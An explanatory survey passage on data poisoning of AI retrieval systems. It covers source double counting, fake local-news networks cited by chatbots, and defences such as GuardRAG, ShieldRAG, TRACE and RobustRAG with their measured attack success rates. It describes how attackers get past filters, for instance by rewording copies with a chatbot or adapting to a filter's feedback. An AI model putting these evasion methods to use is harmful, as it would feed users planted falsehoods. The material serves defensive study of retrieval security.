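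In a sound test, the experimenter would choose the outcome measure in advance, such as the share of answers that put the whippet first. The test would need many target questions that the page could affect, and control questions on similar subjects that it could not. Ideally, the experimenter would prepare pages for a larger set of topics and choose at random which ones to publish. Otherwise, answers on the target topics might already have been changing faster than answers to the control questions.

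The experimenter would then run every question repeatedly on several days before publication and on the same schedule afterwards, mixing target and control questions so that an update to the system affects both. The publication date has to be known, and so does the date on which the system first retrieves the page, because indexing can take days or weeks. Each AI system needs its own results. The estimated effect is

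effect = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before).

For example, if the whippet's share rises from 24% to 42% on the target questions, while a comparable breed's share rises from 27% to 33% on the controls, the estimate is 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the controls removes drift that affects both groups equally.

How far to trust that estimate depends on the number of runs and questions. If the true share is about 30% and each question is run ten times before and ten times after, the change for a single question has a standard deviation of about 20 points from chance alone, so one question could easily show a 12-point rise with no effect at all. With 40 target and 40 control questions, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so the effect would plausibly lie between 3 and 21 points. The real margin would be wider because questions also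 drift at different rates.

Repeating a question more times does not always reveal which item a system most often puts first. When the two leading items were within 10 percentage points of each other, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs identified the right one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. In such cases, reporting how often each item came first is more informative than naming a single winner. To measure the effect of a new page, they recommend testing many questions before and after it is added, because a change in one question's answers can be ordinary variation.

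Search records would show whether an effect arose from retrieving the page or from how the model used it. If the system never retrieved the page, the test doesn't measure how persuasive its text was. The model gave the page little weight if the system retrieved it often but the answers stayed the same. Stored copies of competing pages, like those Sielinski kept, would show whether another website had changed during the test. The experimenter could also delete the page and keep asking to see whether the answers revert, although cached copies may delay any reversal.

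None of this shows whether an answer is correct. A system that retrieves the same false page every time will give the same false answer every time. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, has often been cited by ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, but according to Klonick and DiResta it appears not to have updated any article between 24 April and late August 2026. It still described SpaceX as a private company, so answers based on that text could be consistent with each other and months out of date.

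## When several pages are really one source

A limit per document works only if something also limits how many documents one party can supply. If a system gives each of ten passages a tenth of the weight, someone who controls four of them can change the probability of an answer by up to 0.4. The mathematical guarantees covered later have the same weakness, because they are based on the number of documents.

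Publishing many documents is easy. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website posing as a US think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days in 2026, as part of an effort to make chatbots give pro-Israel arguments. The column does not show that the reports changed any chatbot's answers. A limit per website would have counted them all as one source, but a website is not always the right unit.

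### Pages, websites, owners and original reports

A system could count pages, websites, owners or original reports, meaning the first-hand accounts that other pages repeat. These counts can differ widely.

| Case | Pages | Websites | Owners | First-hand evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wire story in ten newspapers | 10 | 10 | Up to 10 | One agency report |
| Two editors of one encyclopedia | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | One or two items, depending on what the editors read |
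| Ten sites under one owner | 10 or more | 10 | 1 | Anything from none to ten or more reports |
| Two reporters who interviewed the same witness | 2 | 2 | 2 | One witness |

When ten newspapers print the same agency story, ten editors have chosen to run it, but usually only the agency has checked the facts. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, also appeared on the sites of at least four local radio stations. Each copy's code lists NPR's page as the original, so software can group the copies without comparing their text.

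Two editors of an encyclopedia write for the same website, which has one owner. If they worked from different books, they supply two pieces of evidence, but a limit per website would count only one. If one editor copied the other, or one person runs both accounts, there is only one piece of evidence.

The owner's name alone is not enough to tell whether ten sites under one owner are a newspaper group whose newsrooms do their own reporting or a front that repeats one campaign's message.

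Two reporters who rely on the same witness together give good, independent evidence that the witness described a red car. But the second report adds little evidence that the car was red, because both reports depend on what that witness saw.

How a system should count sources also depends on why it is counting them. It needs the number of separate observations to judge whether a claim is true, but to limit an attacker it needs to identify who can change the pages. Someone who hacks one of the ten newspapers alters one copy of the wire story, whereas the owner of ten real newsrooms could make all ten print the same lie. A cautious system would count two pages separately only if they have different origins and different controllers.

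Medical reviewers already group reports that come from the same study. One clinical trial can produce a main paper, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to combining medical studies, tells reviewers to link these reports and treat them as one study.

### The arithmetic of dependent reports

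Each report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of that report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For later reports, both probabilities have to take the earlier reports into account.

If a claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and each independent report triples them, three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), a probability of 27/28, or 96%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would exist whether or not the claim is true, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports would put the chance of error at 1 in 28 when it is 1 in 4.

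Many reports fall between these extremes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for a simple model in which a source forms a view, possibly a wrong one, and then issues three reports, each of which may garble it. Any single report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between the reports, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

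| Correlation between one source's reports | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting every report is right only in the top row, and counting each source once only in the bottom row. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes almost half the value of three agreeing reports.

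### Whether models notice copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed the claims to invented news outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. Because the people were invented, the models had no information about them except the reports. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

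| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that all are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

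The two small models accepted far more false claims after three copies than after one report. For Llama, the effect depended entirely on the outlet names, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. An attacker could therefore get the effect of three sources by publishing the same text under three names. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so extra copies could add little.

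Ten copies persuaded the small models less often than three did, with the rate falling to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Phi4 and Gemini Pro accepted identical text less often when it appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News than under invented names, perhaps because rival organisations rarely publish the same words.

Telling the small models in a note that the copies shared one source had no significant effect. With the same note, Gemini Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them after one report with no note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person that carried the note. The correct response was to count the three copies as a single report, so Gemini Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. Its acceptance also fell, from 100% to 36%, when Metales and colleagues incorrectly labelled three differently worded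 reports as rewrites of one story.

The forced choice between "true" and "false" explains part of this. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, so the two responses were much closer. A system that keeps only the claims its model accepts is still at risk, because a label such as "all from one agency" could lead it to discard true news.

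These models are now old, and some newer ones can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol 2,976 puzzles, each with three reports from each of two sources, along with the error rates and correlations. Both models came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted the reports at every level of correlation. When a source's reports were perfectly correlated, it counted three of them as 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed near the starting probability and gave the reports too little weight.

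The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, which made them less accurate whenever the later reports contained new information. With uncorrelated reports, their typical (root-mean-square) error rose from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. Haiku improved when the correlation was high and got worse when it was low. Whether a "count each source once" rule helps therefore depends on the model as well as the sources. The researchers also tried a milder note explaining that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped less where Haiku was over-counting most.

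No search system has the exact correlation between two web pages. When Shao and colleagues gave Opus and Sol the correlations between reports as numbers, both came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all 998 puzzles. When they replaced the numbers with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were, Opus came that close in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435.

A model can also correctly identify papers that share an origin and still count them as independent. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and asked which of two further papers came from a different trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts. In five separate runs, they showed it the second paper from the same trial and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It marked that paper as independent corroboration every time. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In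 two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five runs, and an instruction to group the papers by study eliminated the error without losing support from a separate trial. Five cases are too few to give a general error rate, and the smaller models tested behaved less consistently.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking and using evidence in more than ten million trials with twelve models. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The researchers describe a model's response with the equation

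log-odds after = w × log-odds before + push from the evidence,

where the odds compare the suggested answer with another one. A perfectly rational reader has w = 1 and keeps the full weight of its earlier view. In arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model with w = 0.4 starts at 99 to 1 in favour of Everest over Fuji, that advantage shrinks to about 6 to 1 before the push towards Fuji is even added.

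They also found that successive pieces of evidence moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. This gives some protection against repetition, but an exact copy should have no additional effect at all, and the same discount undervalues an independent report. The same evidence helped weak models and harmed strong ones, so one fixed weight for outside evidence would not suit every model.

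### Removing the copies first

Since notes in the prompt are unreliable, a system can remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues split the opening of each news article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if the estimated Jaccard overlap of their runs was at least 0.6. They call a set of linked articles a chain. The model then sees only the earliest article in each chain. (Some filters covered later treat clusters of similar documents as a sign of an attack, whereas this method only changes how many times a report counts.)

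Of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs with AI help. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared between outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated content. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

The method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It linked none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded, so an attacker can defeat it by rewriting copies with a chatbot. It is also more likely to miss a copy when there are more of them. If it independently misses each edited copy with a probability of 8%, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and each missed copy looks like a separate source.

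To catch rewrites, the researchers measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article were missing from the earlier one. A rewrite usually repeats the earlier article's details, while a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to add new ones. They counted an article as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new. This test caught 91% of rewrites by phi4, and 74% when the model also invented extra details. It wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 11 of 63 articles that human journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own material.

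The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and used both tests to remove copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14% for plain rewrites and to 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama, because repetition had been persuading Llama of true claims too. When two outlets agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately, removing copies made almost no difference (62% before, 61% after).

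### Limits per site, owner and origin

Ordinary search engines have long restricted how much of a results page one website can fill. Google says in its guide to its ranking systems that its top results generally include no more than two pages from the same site, unless more are especially relevant. Google usually treats subdomains, such as news.example.com, as part of the main site. The rule covers the listings people see, so we cannot infer from it how many pages from one site an AI system reads.

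A limit of this kind would have contained the think tank's hundred reports. It works less well for sites where the public writes the content, because it treats millions of Reddit users as one source and can still let in a planted comment. In the deep-research experiments by Zhang and colleagues, altering one page was often enough to change the answer. A limit of two pages would have helped more in their test that planted text on every page from one subreddit.

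An attacker can get around a per-website limit by using more websites. Before the 2020 US election, Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 sites that posed as local news outlets, according to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*. An attacker doesn't need to own any sites, since vendors sell posts on existing ones. But registering a domain does not guarantee that a system will retrieve it, as Guerra and colleagues found when they left search engines to discover their new sites.

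Systems can also choose results for variety. A standard method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already chosen. One version uses

score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × highest similarity to a chosen passage.

Suppose a copy of the first passage has a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.98, which gives it a score of 0.34. A different passage with a relevance of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.41, so the system selects it instead of the copy.

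Similarity in meaning hardly distinguishes copying from independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues used several embedding models to compare an original article with rewrites of it and with independent reports of the same event. The typical similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports. A rule that favours variety therefore penalises independent confirmation almost as much as copying, and it may select a false page because its invented details make it look different.

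Grouping pages by owner or original report is a better guide to whether they are independent, but it requires information from outside the text. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors. Trial registration numbers serve the same purpose in medicine. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes a more complete record, modelled on the way Muslim scholars authenticated sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Each claim is recorded with the chain of people or programs that passed it on, the weakest link limits its grade, and only independent chains count as corroboration. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system held back every claim that had passed through a rejected link. It failed to grade the least reliable link because that link appeared too rarely in the data used for grading. Anonymous websites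 are even harder to grade, since whoever runs them can leave the chain blank.

### Networks of websites posing as news

Grouping sites by owner would have to handle networks whose owners are unknown, like one NPR investigated. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, ChatGPT told a user that the Democrat Sean McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan" in a Michigan congressional race. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The Beacon was one of 37 connected sites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates, and Huo could not find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

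Ten of the sites each backed one House candidate, and each of those candidates also had a second site that published opinion articles. If a system retrieved both, they would look like two outlets in agreement. A limit per website would not help, because they are separate sites. But the security firm VisionHeight had linked the 37 sites to one another even though their owner was unknown, so a system may be able to group pages by signs of common control. A shared template is another such sign. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reported that an earlier network of at least 51 sites followed one template.

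In a broader audit, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 partisan sites of this type had covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 responses, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, according to the analysts' Politico Magazine article, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). Only one response mentioned that a cited site was partisan. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish much more, which would mean that the number of pages a network produces affects how often its sites appear.

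The analysts built their questions from the sites' own coverage, so the 48.2% does not describe political questions in general. These sites were the sole sources cited in only 7.7% of responses. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells subscribers trust scores that appear beside the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini answers.

Evidence on foreign propaganda is more mixed. In 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated narratives from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. The operation used sites with names such as the "Boston Times". In March 2025, NewsGuard warned that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web to influence chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

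A later test by NewsGuard and NPR was more reassuring. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The chatbots cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many answers counted as failures included useful context.

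Differences in method and subject help explain why these findings seem to conflict. The partisan-site audits counted citations, while the propaganda test judged whether the answer was right, and a chatbot can cite a site in order to reject its claim. Russia's shelling of a famous Ukrainian monastery also drew coverage from many reporters, whereas few outlets may have written about the affordability plans in one Michigan district. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, supports the explanation based on coverage. It found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR.

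None of these audits removed a network's pages and asked the questions again, so they do not measure influence in the sense used here. In the propaganda test, state-linked sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have misled the model, or little else may have been published on the questions it found hard.

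## Filtering and down-weighting suspect documents

Limits on the number of pages per source do little against an attacker who needs only one page. Other defences look for signs that a retrieved passage is false or planted, then remove it or reduce its effect on the answer. Developers test these defences against known attacks and report how often the attacks still succeed. The results are often good, but they do not prove a limit on how much a document unlike those tested could change the answer.

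### Scoring each passage separately

The simplest filters score each passage separately, often by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Perplexity can reveal the garbled text that some attacks produce, but fluent false passages get normal scores.

Edemacu and colleagues based a filter, FilterRAG, on their finding that planted texts are unusually dense in words from the question and the false answer. It has four steps:

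1. The system retrieves more passages than the main model will read.
2. A small language model answers the question from each passage separately. From a passage that names Mount Fuji, it would answer "Mount Fuji".
3. Software counts how often the passage uses words similar in meaning to those in the question or in the small model's answer. It divides this count by the number of different words in the passage.
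4. The system discards passages that score 0.2 or more and gives the main model the highest-ranked of the rest.

For example, if matching words occur 12 times in a passage with 50 different words, the score is 0.24 and the system discards the passage.

With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the filter lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG texts from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% without planted texts. A version that feeds several measurements into a trained classifier reached 80% accuracy. The results depend heavily on the cutoff. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a cutoff of 0.1 held attack success to 5% but removed so many genuine passages that accuracy was only 62%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the attack succeeded 54% of the time.

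FilterRAG scores each passage separately, so in principle it can catch a lone planted one. The tests did not check this, because every question came with two planted and two genuine passages, and they covered only one family of attacks. A more basic problem is that the score, like a search ranking, does not depend on whether the passage's answer is right.

### Looking for passages that are too alike

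When an attacker plants several texts to support one false answer, those texts tend to resemble one another more than genuine passages do. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to find the planted texts. In one of its examples, the question is what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted passages give "World's Best Defender".

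GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and deletes near-duplicates. It then uses embeddings to measure how far each remaining passage is in meaning from its nearest neighbour. In the example, these distances were 0.32 to 0.36 for the planted passages and 0.61 to 0.95 for the others. GuardRAG sorts the distances and sets its cutoff at the middle of the largest gap, here 0.49. Passages closer together than the cutoff are grouped, so the five planted passages formed a cluster and the other five stayed separate.

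Each cluster of at least three passages gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × 1 / (average distance from the cluster's centre).

GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score and gives the rest to the model, which answered the Schmeichel question correctly.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with five planted passages per question.

| Model and defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
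|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, none | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |

With GuardRAG, accuracy under these attacks was 80% to 88%. In a separate test without planted passages, it was 90%.

A single planted passage cannot form a cluster of three. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may become too weak when the system retrieves only a few planted documents, and their comparisons with other defences used three or five. GuardRAG could even help an attacker who plants only one passage. If four genuine passages closely agree and the false one differs, the genuine passages form the only cluster large enough to delete.

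The researchers' own tests show that agreement among genuine passages can trigger the filter. When they added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG deleted 36% of the genuine text and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In another case, on a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, GuardRAG put five planted and four correct passages in one cluster and deleted all nine. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory, but no remaining passage supported its answer.

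### Blocking attention between passages

Dekel and colleagues use sparse attention to block the links between passages. A token can then draw on an earlier token only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The earlier token belongs to the system's instructions.
- The later token belongs to the question or the answer.
- Both tokens belong to the same passage.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In their main test, they planted one document among the retrieved passages, in the position nearest the question. Sparse attention consistently did better in this test than two existing defences, one that detects and filters out planted passages and one that asks a model which passages are reliable. When several documents were planted, combining sparse attention with an existing defence gave the best results.

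This method does not require planted passages to resemble one another, so it is better suited than clustering to catching a single planted document. Dekel and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the planted text was close in meaning to the genuine passages, so a filter that looks for outliers may miss the most effective attacks.

Sparse attention lowered accuracy when no document was planted, because the models had not been trained to use it. A short round of further training restored accuracy. The method also requires control over the model's attention, so a company that accesses a commercial model through an API generally can't use it.

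### Asking the model to check its evidence

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, use the model itself to test the answers that its documents suggest. For the mountain question, the process would run as follows:

1. The system retrieves five passages and drops any that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The model answers from each remaining passage separately, which might produce the candidates "Mount Everest" and "Mount Fuji".
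3. The model writes a new search query for each candidate. The system searches again, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates.
4. The model summarises the new evidence and drops irrelevant, conflicting or unsupported claims.
5. The model separately writes down what it remembers about the question, then answers from this and the summary.

If a single planted passage supplies the answer "Mount Fuji", the second search excludes that passage, so support for the answer must come from elsewhere. The same requirement would make it hard to confirm a true claim that appears on only one page.

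The researchers tested ShieldRAG with three attacks, planting five documents per question. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, its accuracy was 85% to 87% when all five documents came from the same attack, but fell to 77% when they chose the attack at random for each document. Accuracy also fell by at least six percentage points on the other two datasets.

Without a defence, the mixture succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 93% for PoisonedRAG texts alone. But it was harder to defend against, because texts from different attacks share fewer features that a filter can detect. TrustRAG, which clusters passages and then compares the remaining information with the model's memory, also did worse against the mixture than against any of the three attacks alone.

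This study also reports results for a single planted document, which most studies of filters do not. The table gives the Natural Questions results for Llama-3.1-8B, with attacks chosen at random.

| Defence | Accuracy, none planted | Attack success, one planted | Accuracy, one planted | Attack success, five planted | Accuracy, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 22% | 61% | 64% | 30% |
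| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 78% | 13% | 68% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 84% | 5% | 77% |

So a defence that uses clustering can still resist a lone document if it has another way to check the answer. Here that check is partly the model's memory, which covers most of the questions. With no documents, Llama answered 81% of them correctly and GPT-4o answered 90%. GPT-4o with ShieldRAG scored 92% to 93% under the three separate attacks, so discarding every document would have worked almost as well. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform on questions about new products or recent events, which the model is less likely to be able to answer from memory.

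### Tracing a false answer

Some methods identify the documents behind a false answer so that an operator can delete them. RAGForensics does this after someone has noticed the error. It gives a language model the suspect answer and asks which retrieved texts are responsible. Deleting those texts protects later users, but the first user has already received the false answer.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that tries to find the false answer before the model gives it. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model will begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It uses a gradient, which shows how much that probability would change if the token's embedding changed slightly.

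TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur across documents, which might include "Best Defender" in the Schmeichel example. TRACE then repeats the measurement with a recurring phrase as the target and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens appear in several documents again.

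With five retrieved documents, a balanced setting of TRACE required a phrase to recur in four documents at the first check and a token to recur in three at the second. Averaged over three models and three datasets, this setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, a more sensitive setting took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with about 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

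A false-alarm rate of 13% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 retrieves planted text. Among 100,000 questions, TRACE would detect 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in roughly 150 would be real. Many false alarms occur because genuine documents agree with each other. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen, followed by a more careful check.

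They also say that TRACE is not validated for isolated planted documents. Even its more sensitive setting requires a phrase to recur in three documents, so it cannot catch a false answer that appears in only one. They argue that this limitation matters less because attacks with fewer planted documents are less effective. That is true of the older attacks, but the main attack in *One Shot Dominance* usually succeeded with a single document.

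### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Success rates for defences, like those for attacks, are hard to compare across papers. Jiao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both planted five PoisonedRAG texts per Natural Questions item. Without a defence, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 40% of the time in Jiao's study and 95% in Wei's. Jiao's team gave the model ten passages, Wei's gave it five, and the two teams scored answers differently.

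In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks were designed to produce a particular false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer. The table shows the range of results for the seven false-answer attacks, with GPT-4o mini answering 100 questions from Natural Questions.

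| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| Rewording the question | 60–96% | 0–27% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | 0–34% |
| Filter on the size of each text's embedding | 50–97% | 0–34% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% |

The two simple filters changed the success rate of each attack by at most two percentage points. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which prompt the model to sort its evidence, left attack success rates of 33% to 69%. TrustRAG did far better, but planted texts filled most of the five results, so many of its correct answers probably came from the model's memory.

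Adding more correct documents to the corpus also reduced attack success without any filter. In the original data, most questions retrieved only one correct text. Adding a moderate number of correct texts cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 11%, and adding a large number cut it to 3%. An attack designed to make each planted text as effective as possible remained more successful, with its rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. This remedy works only for subjects on which someone can supply many correct documents.

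### Why a low success rate is not a limit

As with insertion influence, a test can miss the most effective document. For n questions, let s(qᵢ, d) be 1 if planting document d makes the system give the attacker's answer to question qᵢ, and 0 otherwise. If the researchers planted document dᵢ for question qᵢ, then

measured success = (1/n) × Σ s(qᵢ, dᵢ)

worst-case success = (1/n) × Σ max over d of s(qᵢ, d).

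The measured rate is at most the worst-case rate and may be far lower. A test with several planted documents works the same way, with d standing for the whole set.

An attacker who knows about a defence can search for documents that get past it. Jiao and colleagues tested this against GuardRAG, using HotpotQA and Llama-2-13B. Ordinary PoisonedRAG texts succeeded 6% of the time. Splitting the planted texts into two differently written groups did not change that rate. Because GuardRAG deletes only one cluster and still removed 99% of the planted texts, the two groups must nearly always have been in the same cluster. When the simulated attacker could use feedback from the filter to choose the texts, the attack's success rate rose to 23% and accuracy fell to 64%.

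Wei and colleagues let an attacker who knew about ShieldRAG's word-overlap filter rewrite documents up to ten times per question, which raised attack success on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%. They did not test an attacker who could also see the final answers and learn from them. The 27% figure is not an upper limit, since it comes from one particular search for successful rewrites.

In their survey of 135 works, Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew how those defences worked. They point out that many filters assume planted text looks abnormal, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus. They recommend relying more on where a document came from, how it behaves across many questions and whether it changes the answer.

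Small samples add further uncertainty, even when the attack stays the same. Many of these experiments used 100 questions per dataset. If an attack fails on all 100, its true success rate on similar questions could still be about 3%. Results also vary between runs. With five planted documents per HotpotQA question, attacks on ShieldRAG succeeded 14% of the time in the main experiment and 17% to 20% in three later runs with different combinations of documents.

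Combining defences reduces the success of attacks but does not eliminate it. Qian found that, with one planted document per question, a combination of defences cut attack success from 57.5% to 25.6% but made the system six times slower. An attacker who adapted to one of these defences regained about six percentage points of the retrieval rate.

### Reasons to use them anyway

Most attackers will not have studied a particular system's filter, and people who publish honest mistakes are not trying to evade it. A defence that stops most known attacks can therefore prevent a good deal of harm, even without a formal guarantee.

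Some of these defences also need little computation. GuardRAG makes no extra calls to the language model. Because it shortens the input, it used about 408 tokens per question, compared with 1,466 to 1,979 for three other defences. Its clustering still takes time, and it took 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for the fastest of the three. Sparse attention changes only which tokens the model can draw on. ShieldRAG needs much more computation, averaging nine model calls per question and taking 4.6 to 4.9 times as long to run as an undefended system.

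The loss of useful information can also be small. Across three attacks and three datasets, GuardRAG removed an average of 87% to 100% of the planted passages and no more than 10% of the genuine ones. On Natural Questions with no planted documents, ShieldRAG raised Llama's accuracy from 79% to 87%, but it lowered another model's accuracy on MS MARCO from 91% to 87%.

A filter can also make the next stage more reliable. Suppose a system takes a majority vote over ten passages, of which five give the correct answer, "Everest", and five give "Fuji". If a filter removes three of the false passages and one of the true ones, Everest wins by four votes to two. But if an attacker gets all five false passages past the filter and it still removes one true passage, Fuji wins by five votes to four. The vote's protection then depends on the filter, so a proof that the whole system is robust has to account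 for the filter's mistakes.

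## Proving a limit by answering from each passage separately

A vote can limit one passage's effect on an answer without anyone judging whether the passage looks suspicious. If the model answers from each of ten passages separately, a planted passage controls only one of the ten answers, whatever text it contains. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea. It was the first method with a certificate for free-text answers. Earlier certificates covered classification, where a system chooses from a short, fixed list of outputs.

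Filters can't easily offer such a proof. *SMSR* (2026), which applies a similar certificate to the stored memories of AI agents, argues that a filter based only on a text's content has no worst-case guarantee, because some fluent false text will always pass. The argument assumes that an attacker can write fluent text to match any target embedding, so it is most convincing for filters that score embeddings. RobustRAG's proof depends on how many passages the attacker controls, not on what they contain.

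### The attacker and the guarantee

RobustRAG assumes an attacker can place up to k′ passages among the k the system retrieves, with any content and at any rank. The attacker also knows the defence and its settings, the model's weights, the corpus and the user's question. The main analysis covers injection, in which the attacker adds passages but can't edit the original ones. If the system keeps ten passages and the attacker adds one, the original tenth passage drops out and the other nine stay unchanged.

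Let M(r, a) be a score for the answer r when the reference answer is a. For a short question, M is 1 if r contains a, and 0 otherwise. For a biography, another language model gives a score from 0 to 100. The system is τ-robust on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the system could give after an allowed corruption.

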